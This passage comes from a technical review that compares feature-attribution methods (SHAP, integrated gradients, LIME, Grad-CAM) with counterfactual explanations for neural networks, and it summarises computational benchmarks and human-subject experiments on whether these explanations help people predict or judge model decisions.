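The repaired weights still can't be used to tell whether changing one feature would be enough to change the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show this with a logistic regression that refuses loans when the predicted risk of default exceeds 23%. One applicant could have obtained a loan with either an average loan amount or an average income, and SHAP gave each feature a weight of 0.5. When the threshold was 2.5 percentage points stricter, the applicant would have had to change both, but the weights stayed the same.

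Counterfactuals can lose information too. In the example with three features, setting A3 to 0 lowers the score from 22 to 2 but leaves the counterfactual explanation unchanged. If a bank uses the score to set an interest rate, A3 matters a great deal, and only the attribution shows this. Fernández-Loría and colleagues say that attribution methods were never designed to explain decisions. Their argument is persuasive for someone who has been refused a loan and wants to know what would change the outcome, but it doesn't show that attributions explain the score poorly.

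Counterfactuals also share a weakness with SHAP in that both depend on the values that replace the original ones. When the replacements were averages over all applicants, one applicant who was refused a loan had six counterfactual explanations, one of which was a loan amount $16,122 above average. When the replacements were the values expected for similar approved applicants, the loan amount was only $123 above the expected value, and the only remaining explanation was an income $32,568 below the expected value.

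Counterfactual search was more stable and much faster than SHAP in a test with many features. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Facebook Likes to predict whether a user is over 50. For a user with 64 Likes, only one page was among SHAP's top three in all five runs. Getting the same top three every time took eight times as many samples and 21 seconds per run, whereas the counterfactual search took a tenth of a second.

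### Validity, distance and plausibility

Most counterfactual methods for tabular data almost always flip the classifier's decision. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz et al., 2026) tested 14 methods on 18 datasets under the same conditions, and most of the methods that explain individual decisions reached perfect validity. Methods for time series are less reliable. On one standard dataset in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026), Glacier flipped only 36% of decisions and M-CELS only 23%. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) found that Glacier's success rate fell to zero on some datasets.

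Methods that find plausible counterfactuals usually make larger changes. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2026) compared four methods on a neural network for credit approval. Implausibility here is a rescaled distance to the nearest real examples. Lower values are better in every column except the last.

| Method | Distance | Share of features changed | Implausibility | Network's confidence in the new class |
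|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| DiCE | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| CARE (genetic search) | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| GradCFA | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The simplest method made the smallest changes but had the worst plausibility score. GradCFA's lead is probably overstated, because Sanderson and colleagues chose its settings using the test data. A good plausibility score also doesn't guarantee usable advice. To move one person from overweight to normal weight, all five of GradCFA's counterfactuals reduced the person's height, by 3 to 10 centimetres. People of the resulting height and weight exist, but the person can't choose to become shorter.

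### Plausible or true to the network

Very different counterfactuals can all be valid. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) used three methods to turn a handwritten nine into a seven. The network confidently classified all three results as sevens. One was almost indistinguishable from the original, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third looked like a real seven.

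Altmeyer and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter definition of faithfulness, under which a counterfactual should resemble what the network has learned about the target class. To measure this, they start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them to raise the score for the target class, adding noise at each step. The results are samples of what the network has learned is typical of the class. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to these samples, and implausibility is its average distance to real examples of the class.

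Their own method, ECCCo, adds one penalty that favours inputs with a high score for the target class and another that discourages uncertain predictions. REVISE instead searches within a generative model of the data. The table shows results on California housing data for ordinary networks and for networks also trained to model the data (lower is better).

| Networks | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
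|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Trained to model the data | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Trained to model the data | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Trained to model the data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE produced realistic counterfactuals even though the networks had not learned a realistic picture of the data. ECCCo's counterfactuals were less plausible but closer to what the networks had learned. This conflict between plausibility and faithfulness mostly disappeared for the second group of networks. On images of handwritten digits, unfaithfulness scores varied very little, from 0.243 to 0.250.

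ECCCo has an advantage on the unfaithfulness measure because its penalty uses the same score that generates the samples. The same counterfactual can also have different unfaithfulness values for two networks that classify every input identically. This is because adding the same function of the input to every class score leaves all class probabilities unchanged but changes which inputs have a high score, and therefore the samples.

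Another approach changes the network, as adversarial training does. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generated counterfactuals during training and penalised the network when they differed from real examples. The counterfactuals' implausibility fell by an average of 16% over nine datasets, and by about 10% on three of the four real-world tabular datasets.

### When the model is retrained

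Counterfactuals can become invalid when an organisation updates its model. The nearest counterfactual is especially vulnerable because it lies at the threshold. An applicant who raises x1 to exactly 2 is rejected if the updated network requires 2.1. If the threshold is equally likely to move up or down, half of such counterfactuals fail, however small the move.

Failure rates therefore depend on how far each counterfactual lies beyond the threshold and on how the model changes, so a rate from one experiment can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *RecourseBench*, point out that robustness to new data needs a different test from robustness to a switch between similar models. Methods such as the one in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) aim to guarantee validity after an update. (Fokkema and colleagues' impossibility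 theorem concerns small changes in the input, not changes in the model.)

People who follow the advice in a counterfactual explanation can themselves cause it to fail. Suppose a bank lends to groups with a repayment rate of at least 60%. Of 100 applicants with pets, 80 repay, compared with half of those without. If 300 applicants without pets each buy a pet and repay no more often than before, the rate among pet owners falls to (80 + 150)/400, or 57.5%. A model retrained on these data rejects all 400 pet owners.

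*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) studies this effect for three methods. Ordinary counterfactuals and a method that accounts for how features affect one another often became invalid after people acted on them, because both recommended changing features that don't cause the real outcome. The third method avoids this cause of failure by recommending only changes that improve the real outcome, such as the ability to repay.

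### Hybrid methods

Some methods compute an attribution from counterfactuals. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) searches for the image region that most changes the decision when a generative model fills it with plausible content. The resulting saliency maps were more compact and had fewer artefacts than maps made by blurring regions or filling them with noise. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) uses generated faces to compute necessity and sufficiency scores for whole attributes instead of pixels.

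*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) proposes using counterfactuals as the baselines for SHAP. The attribution then explains why the input scored lower than inputs that would have been accepted, and the method also gives the direction in which each feature should change. For the small network with a required score of 2, the baseline is (2, 3) and the attribution for (1, 3) is (−1, 0), which correctly attributes the whole shortfall to x1.

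With a required score of 4, the baseline is (4, 4) and the Shapley values are (−2.5, −0.5). Both features now correctly have negative values, but an applicant couldn't tell from these values that both must change. IG with the same baseline gives (−3, 0), because x1 is the smaller number along the line from the baseline to the input. An applicant who relied on IG would again ignore x2 and be rejected.

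*Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) applies Shapley values to the changes within one existing counterfactual. This can help show which change contributed most to the new score, but the resulting explanation can be no better than the counterfactual it starts from.

### Recent comparisons on neural networks

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 directly compare counterfactuals with attributions on neural networks. The large benchmarks by Furman and colleagues and by Ahmed and colleagues, the latter covering 27 methods, compare counterfactual methods only with one another.

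Sanderson and colleagues' GradCFA computes an attribution by averaging the gradients along its counterfactual search, and its top feature matched SHAP's on all three of their networks. Holding that feature fixed made the search fail each time. On the obesity data, the network's confidence in the target class reached only 0.18 when weight couldn't change. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues found the opposite, with near-zero sufficiency. Weight largely determines obesity, so a dominant feature explains some of the difference. GradCFA also penalises implausible changes and stops after a fixed number of attempts, so it may have missed counterfactuals that a less restricted search would find.

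*Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) used both sufficiency and necessity to train a saliency method for time series. The first stage selected moments that were enough to preserve the network's prediction. A second stage that also rewarded necessity improved both properties on the real-world datasets, so the two can be compatible within one attribution.

Altmeyer and colleagues used counterfactual training to make networks rely less on features that people can't change, such as age. They then measured IG's attributions to those features and the distance to the nearest counterfactual that left them unchanged. Both measures fell on six of nine datasets, although the drop in distance was not statistically significant on one of them. On the other three, the measures moved in opposite directions. For one credit dataset, sensitivity to age, as measured by IG, rose from 0.16 to 0.71 while the distance fell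 by 66%. For another, the sensitivity fell from 0.20 to zero while the distance rose by 18%. These results are compatible because IG measures how much age contributes to the score, while the distance depends on how strongly the network responds to the other features. An auditor checking for reliance on age therefore needs IG, while an applicant needs the distance because they can't change their age.

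## Experiments on whether attribution maps help people

The comparisons so far were mostly computational. We need experiments with people to find out whether they learn anything from attribution maps or make better decisions with them.

### Measuring what people learn

Many of these experiments use forward simulation, in which people study examples with explanations and then predict a network's decisions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out how to keep such a test fair:

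- The test inputs should come without explanations, because an explanation can give away the answer. A map that was green for every "wolf" and red for every "husky" would let people predict perfectly without learning anything about the network.
- A comparison should show people the same examples without explanations, since they also learn from the decisions alone.
- The test should include as many wrong decisions as right ones. If a network classifies 95% of photographs correctly, someone who ignores the explanations and just names the animal will predict 95% of its decisions.
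- People should have to answer every question. Otherwise the test favours explanations that apply to only a few inputs.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students. LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11 percentage points for a network that predicts income from tabular data (95% confidence interval 2 to 20), but by only 1 point for a network that classifies film reviews (−9 to 11). The students always took the test without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the gain. The other four methods raised accuracy by 5 points or less on the income task, which suggests that practice doesn't account for all of LIME's gain.

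The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped. Explanations that combined several methods were among the highest rated but didn't clearly help.

Ratings are still common because they are easy to collect. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students whether gradient maps from their adversarially trained networks gave "sufficient information to understand the model's decision". The answers show whether the students felt informed, but not whether the maps were right or the students read them correctly. Confidence ratings also don't show whether people understood an explanation. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a study of LIME and SHAP, participants' confidence didn't correlate with their scores on questions about LIME. Confident participants with high expertise often answered faster and scored lower.

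### Predicting the network's decisions

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) describes a large early experiment on forward simulation with 1,150 online participants. After exclusions, about 240 people remained in each of three tasks, or roughly 30 for each type of explanation. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's decisions, and most also saw maps. They then predicted the network's decisions on seven new images without maps.

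One task repeated the wolf and husky test from the original LIME experiment, adding the separate comparison group that experiment lacked. Another used leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. The third used red foxes and kit foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confuses.

The table shows each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score falls, was the only perturbation-based method.

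| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

For wolves and huskies, Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from 62% to 82%. For leaves, the best methods raised it from 75% to about 85%. Grad-CAM and occlusion reached 83% on leaves, which was not significantly better than no map, but with 30 people in a group, that doesn't show that they were worse than SmoothGrad.

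The maps in the last row are a control. They highlight whatever stands out in the image, regardless of the network, and they didn't help in any task. The gains in the other rows therefore came from information about the network and not just from having something extra to look at.

No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows where the network found its evidence but not what it found there. If the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people can't tell from it whether the network responded to the ears' size, shape or colour. In support of this, the researchers found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison rests on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

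Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a smaller benefit. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, everyone saw 12 similar examples with the network's decisions, and half also saw maps of those examples made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). People who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the decisions correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045), but they were no more confident.

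The maps did change what people noticed. Parts of the animal, such as legs and ears, made up 84% of the features mentioned by people with maps, compared with 55% for people without. The maps may have drawn attention away from properties such as lighting and contrast, which can affect a network but have no particular location in the image.

Participants found the network's mistakes hardest to predict. Across all groups, they were right 79% of the time when the network correctly detected an animal. Even with maps, they predicted only 49% of its false detections and 44% of the animals it missed, no better than chance. They expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in 43%.

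Alqaraawi and colleagues tested only one attribution method, LRP, so their experiment can show whether having a map helps but can't compare methods. They had considered LIME but chose LRP because most people in their pilot studies preferred its maps.

### Judging the network and doing its task

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) is a systematic review of 68 experiments and interview studies on saliency maps. It distinguishes between using a map to find out what a network is doing, as a developer does, and using one to help identify what is in a picture, as someone sorting photographs does.

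Of the 47 studies that compared attribution maps with no maps, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The figures total more than 100% because one study could find different effects under different conditions. The percentages don't reflect the size of the effects, and the review set no minimum quality for studies. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of how people performed.

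Benefits were more common when people judged the network, especially when they were looking for a bias. Even then the help was limited, as in the study of unsuspected shortcuts. Maps didn't help people understand why a network confuses similar classes. (The review includes all three of Colin and colleagues' tasks, so it isn't independent support for their results.)

Attribution maps rarely helped people classify images themselves, whether the images were easy or hard. The exception was teaching, where people who saw maps while learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test.

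The effect also depended on whether the network was right. Maps helped people judge the network mostly when it was wrong, because they could reveal that it was relying on the wrong part of the image. They helped people classify images only when the network was right, and sometimes led people to accept its wrong answers.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether attribution maps help a person and a classifier make better decisions together. They showed 320 people without special training a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some groups also saw a map or three similar training photographs with the same label. One of the maps came from Extremal Perturbation, a perturbation-based method that searches for the small region that gives the highest class score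 by itself.

| Shown in addition to the confidence | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

No map made a significant difference for everyday photographs. For dog breeds, people shown Extremal Perturbation maps or similar photographs did significantly worse than people shown only the classifier's confidence. Most people know few dog breeds, and a map covering much of the dog's body gave them little reason to reject a wrong label.

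About two thirds of the labels in this test were wrong, half of them because of adversarial changes to the photographs. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy for the usual mix of unaltered photographs, and compared it with the accuracy of a rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence.

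On everyday photographs, the rule was right 81% of the time. People who saw only the classifier's confidence were right 85% of the time, and people who also saw a map beat the rule by 6 to 8 percentage points. Even the group whose maps were made without the classifier did this well. Those maps may have helped people examine the object, but they contained no information about how the classifier reached its decision. On photographs of dogs, people with maps did worse than the rule.

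In the wolf and leaf experiments, by contrast, maps made without the network didn't help. People need information about a network to predict what it will do, but they can check its label mainly by looking carefully at the picture.

### Gradient-based and perturbation-based maps

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME with two gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. Its 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 classes of photograph, they looked at three images with maps and estimated how often a ResNet-50 classifies images of that class correctly. They then predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly.

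| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the accuracy estimate (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

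Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the methods, but participants' performance did. They did better with Grad-CAM than with LIME on both tasks, and better than with guided backpropagation on the accuracy estimates. Guided backpropagation had the best values on four of seven computational metrics, including deletion. Before collecting the data, Kares and colleagues predicted that it would also do best with people.

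Grad-CAM's advantage over LIME was small, at 3.2 points on the accuracy estimates (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.1) and about 3 points on single images. It can't be attributed to gradients in general, because guided backpropagation also uses them and wasn't significantly better than LIME. The maps also looked very different, and people may simply find Grad-CAM's smooth areas of colour easier to read than LIME's separate patches or guided backpropagation's fine edges. The experiment had no control group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the three methods helped.

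In other experiments, gradient-based methods did not consistently outperform the alternatives. With the wolves, occlusion ranked between Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, and Nguyen and colleagues found no significant difference between Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation on either set of photographs. Kares and colleagues cite a game-based experiment in which Grad-CAM helped people more than LIME, and another, with only 20 participants, in which the two gave similar accuracy.

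For text, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME with IG on a BERT model that detects fake hotel reviews. Participants guessed the model's decision on a review, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence without changing what it said about the hotel. The model's output updated as they typed. People detect fake reviews with about 60% accuracy, compared with the model's 90%, so participants couldn't succeed just by judging the reviews themselves. They practised on 20 reviews with the important words highlighted, then took the test on 10 others without highlighting.

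Neither LIME nor IG clearly improved people's guesses on the test reviews or helped them lower the model's confidence. A simple linear model trained to imitate BERT did help. Its weights showed which words generally counted towards "fake" or "genuine", and people could apply this to new reviews. A LIME or IG explanation covers only one review, so people have to work out the general pattern.

The same experiment shows that an explanation can help people while they can see it without teaching them much that lasts. During practice with a separate linear classifier, people who could see its weights flipped 37% of its decisions, compared with 8% for people who could not. In the test, when nobody could see the weights, the figures were 16% and 15%. People who had practised with the weights still lowered the model's confidence a little more, by 8.9 points compared with 5.9.

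None of these experiments compares KernelSHAP with a gradient-based method. Nguyen and colleagues tried SHAP, IG and the plain gradient in a pilot study but dropped all three because the maps looked too noisy to be useful. LIME is also uncommon in this research. In Müller's review, 57% of the studies used Grad-CAM and only 10% used LIME.

The choice of method may matter less than the task. Müller found that methods differed most when people saw only the highlighted parts of an image and had to name the object, which is unlike most real uses. In other tasks, even badly distorted maps often made little difference. For instance, people estimated ages from photographs of faces about as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones.

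### Faithfulness metrics and human performance

There is only weak evidence that faithfulness metrics predict how much a map helps people, so developers can't rely on them to choose a method without running an experiment. Colin and colleagues compared how much each method helped people with its deletion score, a measure of faithfulness, and found little relation, or possibly a negative one. Some of the least useful methods on the wolf and leaf tasks had some of the best deletion scores.

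Localisation metrics, which measure how well a map picks out the object, correlated little better with people's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on images of dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets of images.

Kares and colleagues tested whether people estimated the network's accuracy better for classes whose maps scored better on the metrics. With guided backpropagation and LIME, estimates were better for classes with better deletion scores. Several other relations were reversed. With LIME, for example, estimates were worse for classes with better insertion scores or more stable maps. These relations are based on only 12 classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not between classes, so a few classes that were easy to judge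 for other reasons could have produced them.

Kares and colleagues treated low values of a metric called sparseness as a sign of a concise map, which may explain one of the surprising results. Guided backpropagation had the highest sparseness and also the most concise maps by their other measure, so high sparseness probably indicates a concise map. If so, more concise maps went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, as one would expect.

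Faithfulness may still matter to people despite these weak correlations, because deletion is an unreliable measure of it and maps from different methods also differ in how easy they are to read. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by creating their own explanations, so they knew exactly how correct each one was and could keep the appearance the same.

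Baer and colleagues showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A curve's class depended on whether it contained an added peak or an added valley, which sat among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap marked the place to look but didn't show whether it held a peak or a valley. To make an explanation less correct, they slid the highlighted region sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the true feature. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions for 20 more with heatmaps but no feedback.

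| Correctness of the heatmap | Decisions predicted correctly | People who agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Participants were clearly less accurate with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85% and 100% correct heatmaps was inconclusive, since the true effect could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. Accuracy hardly fell further when heatmaps were less than 70% correct, probably because it was already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

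Many people gained little even from fully correct heatmaps. Of the 51 who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the peaks or valleys as the pattern the AI used. Some people may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. Others may have looked only at the colours. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap when asked what the AI was using.

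The heatmaps didn't come from a real attribution method, so the experiment can't show whether gradients or perturbation work better. Every participant saw a heatmap, so it also can't show whether a poor one is worse than none. The experiment does show that errors in an explanation can reduce what people learn, but there is no way to convert a deletion score into a position on Baer and colleagues' scale.

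When heatmaps were less correct, people's sense of understanding fell much less than their performance. With heatmaps that were 55% correct, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group predicted its decisions barely better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), and mostly didn't correlate when they weren't. A developer who relies on satisfaction surveys could therefore miss that an explanation is misleading people.

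## Experiments on whether counterfactuals help people

A counterfactual image could show what the network detected in the highlighted region, which the heatmaps of foxes did not. If cloudy patches fade from an X-ray as the diagnosis changes from pneumonia to healthy, the viewer can see that the network responds to cloudiness.

### Counterfactual X-rays compared with heatmaps

Mertes and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison in *GANterfactual*. They trained a convolutional network to detect pneumonia and a generative model to produce counterfactuals. They randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactuals, LIME heatmaps or heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Only eight had any experience in health care.

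Each participant saw 12 X-rays, each with a slider that gradually turned it into its counterfactual or faded in the heatmap. They predicted the network's diagnosis and then found out what it was. The network had misdiagnosed six of the 12, so medical knowledge alone wasn't enough to predict its diagnoses. The table gives the advantage of counterfactuals over each type of heatmap in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

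| Outcome | Measure | Over LIME | Over LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the network's diagnosis | Share of X-rays predicted correctly | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Describing what the network looks for | Two written answers, scored from 0 to 2 in total | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations | Questionnaire | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the network | Two questions | not significant | 0.58 |
| Belief that they could detect pneumonia with such explanations | One question | 0.66 | 0.78 |

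An advantage of 1.55 is very large. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with counterfactuals did better than about 94% of the people with LIME.

But this result probably overstates what people learned about the network, because they could see the explanation while making each prediction. Hase and Bansal had warned that an explanation can reveal the answer, and these counterfactuals usually did. The generative model flipped the network's diagnosis for about 95% of X-rays, so if the slider added cloudiness, the network had almost certainly called the original healthy. The heatmaps didn't reveal the diagnosis in this way, since they highlighted similar parts of the lungs for both diagnoses. In normal use, people see the diagnosis along with the explanation, so they don't need to predict it.

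The written descriptions are better evidence because they concern the network's general behaviour. Participants got one point for mentioning something like cloudiness as a sign of pneumonia and another for mentioning clear lungs as a sign of health. People who had seen heatmaps often named organs or regions instead, such as the abdomen. The scoring is valid only if the network relied on cloudiness, which is plausible because cloudiness defined the dataset's pneumonia class. But if the network also used a shortcut, a participant who noticed it would have got no credit for that.

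Mertes and colleagues also made the counterfactuals more extreme than was needed to change the diagnosis, by training the generative model to make the network certain of the new one. The exaggeration probably helped beginners see what was changing, but it gives a poor idea of how much change is enough.

The results for trust are harder to interpret. The paper's abstract reports that counterfactuals did better than both heatmap methods on trust and emotions, but only the differences from LRP were statistically significant. People shown LIME heatmaps trusted the network about as much as people shown counterfactuals, although they were much worse at predicting its diagnoses. It's also unclear whether more trust was desirable, since the network had misdiagnosed half of the X-rays they saw.

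### Compared with plain examples

Mertes and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their experiment can't show how much counterfactuals add to looking at X-rays and the network's decisions. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) included such a comparison in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*. They generated pictures of two imaginary animal species, built from blocks, that differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also related to its species, so a network could use them as shortcuts.

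Sixt and colleagues controlled the pictures, so they could change one attribute at a time and measure the network's response. Changing the legs flipped 42% of decisions, changing the colour 7% and changing the blocks' shape 4%. Changing the background or the animal's posture also flipped a few decisions, but in no consistent direction, so the correct answer for these two attributes was "irrelevant".

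The main experiment had 240 participants, of whom 192 remained after exclusions. One group saw rows of counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changed until the network classified it as the other species. Another group saw 50 ordinary pictures sorted into five columns by the network's score. Everyone then judged whether each attribute was relevant to the network. The table shows the percentage who answered correctly.

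| Attribute | Correct answer | Sorted examples | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | relevant | 86 | 100 |
| Colour | relevant | 59 | 82 |
| Shape of the blocks | relevant | 93 | 90 |
| Background | irrelevant | 96 | 79 |
| Posture | irrelevant | 70 | 71 |
| Average | | 81 | 85 |

The difference in the averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals did significantly better for the legs and the colour and significantly worse for the background, although Sixt and colleagues had not planned these separate comparisons.

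The counterfactuals caused the errors about the background by changing it slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background colour shifted by an average of 0.045, compared with 0.44 for the animal's colour. Twenty-one people noticed the shift, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

Some people missed the colour for another reason, which was that they expected a relevant attribute to determine the answer in every case. A single blue animal of the "wrong" species therefore convinced them that colour was irrelevant. Counterfactuals reduce this problem by showing the colour change within one animal.

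A third group saw concept-based explanations, which highlight regions associated with patterns inside the network. They got 32% of answers right, below the 50% expected from guessing. Many couldn't tell whether an animal was highlighted for its colour, shape or position. This fits the results with X-rays, where cloudy and clear lungs occupy the same place. Counterfactuals may therefore be better than highlighting when the evidence is a colour or texture, but not much better than a well-organised set of examples.

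### Learning to tell birds apart

Explanations can also teach people to do a network's task. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019), graduate students learned to distinguish pairs of similar bird species. They practised on nine photographs per pair, then classified five new ones without help.

When a student made a mistake in practice, one version of the lesson showed a counterfactual. It marked a region of the photograph and a region from a photograph of the other species, and replacing the first region with the second would push the network towards that species. A second version showed a Grad-CAM map, and a third only told the student that the answer was wrong.

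Students classified 78.8% of the test photographs correctly after seeing counterfactuals, 74.3% after seeing Grad-CAM explanations and 71.1% after seeing no explanation. With only 26 students, these differences could easily be chance. Goyal and colleagues report a confidence level of 87% for the advantage over no explanation and 51% for the advantage over Grad-CAM, both below the 95% researchers usually require. Nine people with no knowledge of machine learning improved from 61.7% without explanations to 72.4% with counterfactuals, but this group is even smaller.

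The test photographs came without explanations, so the scores reflect what students remembered. They measure knowledge of birds, though, and not of the network.

### Making decisions with a model's help

Success at predicting a model's output may not carry over to real decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that results on such simplified tasks did not predict results on actual decision-making tasks. People's opinions of the explanations didn't predict their performance either.

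Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested explanations on people making decisions with a model's help. They asked 782 people whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. For each of 32 cases, people made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their answer. Depending on their group, they also saw a counterfactual, the most similar known cases, one of two kinds of attribution, or no explanation.

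Wang and Yin examined whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. The effects differed greatly between the two tasks, and Wang and Yin attribute this to how familiar people were with each subject. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) report in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* that counterfactuals improved people's understanding of the model in Wang and Yin's study but did not reliably increase their confidence or trust.

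*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) compared counterfactuals with SHAP. The 559 participants each rated 30 real defendants from 0 to 10 for the risk of committing another crime before trial. One group saw only the defendant's details, and the others also saw a model's risk score, with or without an explanation. The model was a set of decision trees rather than a neural network, but SHAP and the counterfactual method DiCE can explain both.

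The accuracy measure is 1 minus the average squared error, so a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.80, and people without it scored about 0.71. The last column shows how much of that gap each group closed.

| Shown with the defendant's details | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score only | 0.76 | 56% |
| Score and all SHAP attributions | 0.76 | 54% |
| Score and the top SHAP feature in each direction | 0.75 | 47% |
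| Score and three varied counterfactuals | 0.75 | 45% |
| Score and three counterfactuals limited to three features | 0.74 | 38% |

No explanation led to significantly better predictions than the risk score alone. Scores were also low in absolute terms, since answering 5 for every defendant would score 0.75.

When the model's score was wrong, however, people who saw the varied counterfactuals did significantly better than people who saw only the score, while people who saw SHAP attributions did not. The group that saw varied counterfactuals was also the only one whose opinion of the model's accuracy matched the accuracy it had experienced. People who saw all the SHAP attributions were the only group to judge the model's fairness correctly. Ibrahim and colleagues ran many such tests, so one or two of these results may be due to chance, but catching a model's mistakes is important enough to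 justify repeating the experiment.

Participants said most of the explanations were moderately useful, but those who found them more useful didn't predict better. Some complained that the counterfactuals described people very unlike the defendant, with far more convictions or a very different age. Others said they learned how the model could have reached a different decision but not why it had reached this one.

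### What people prefer

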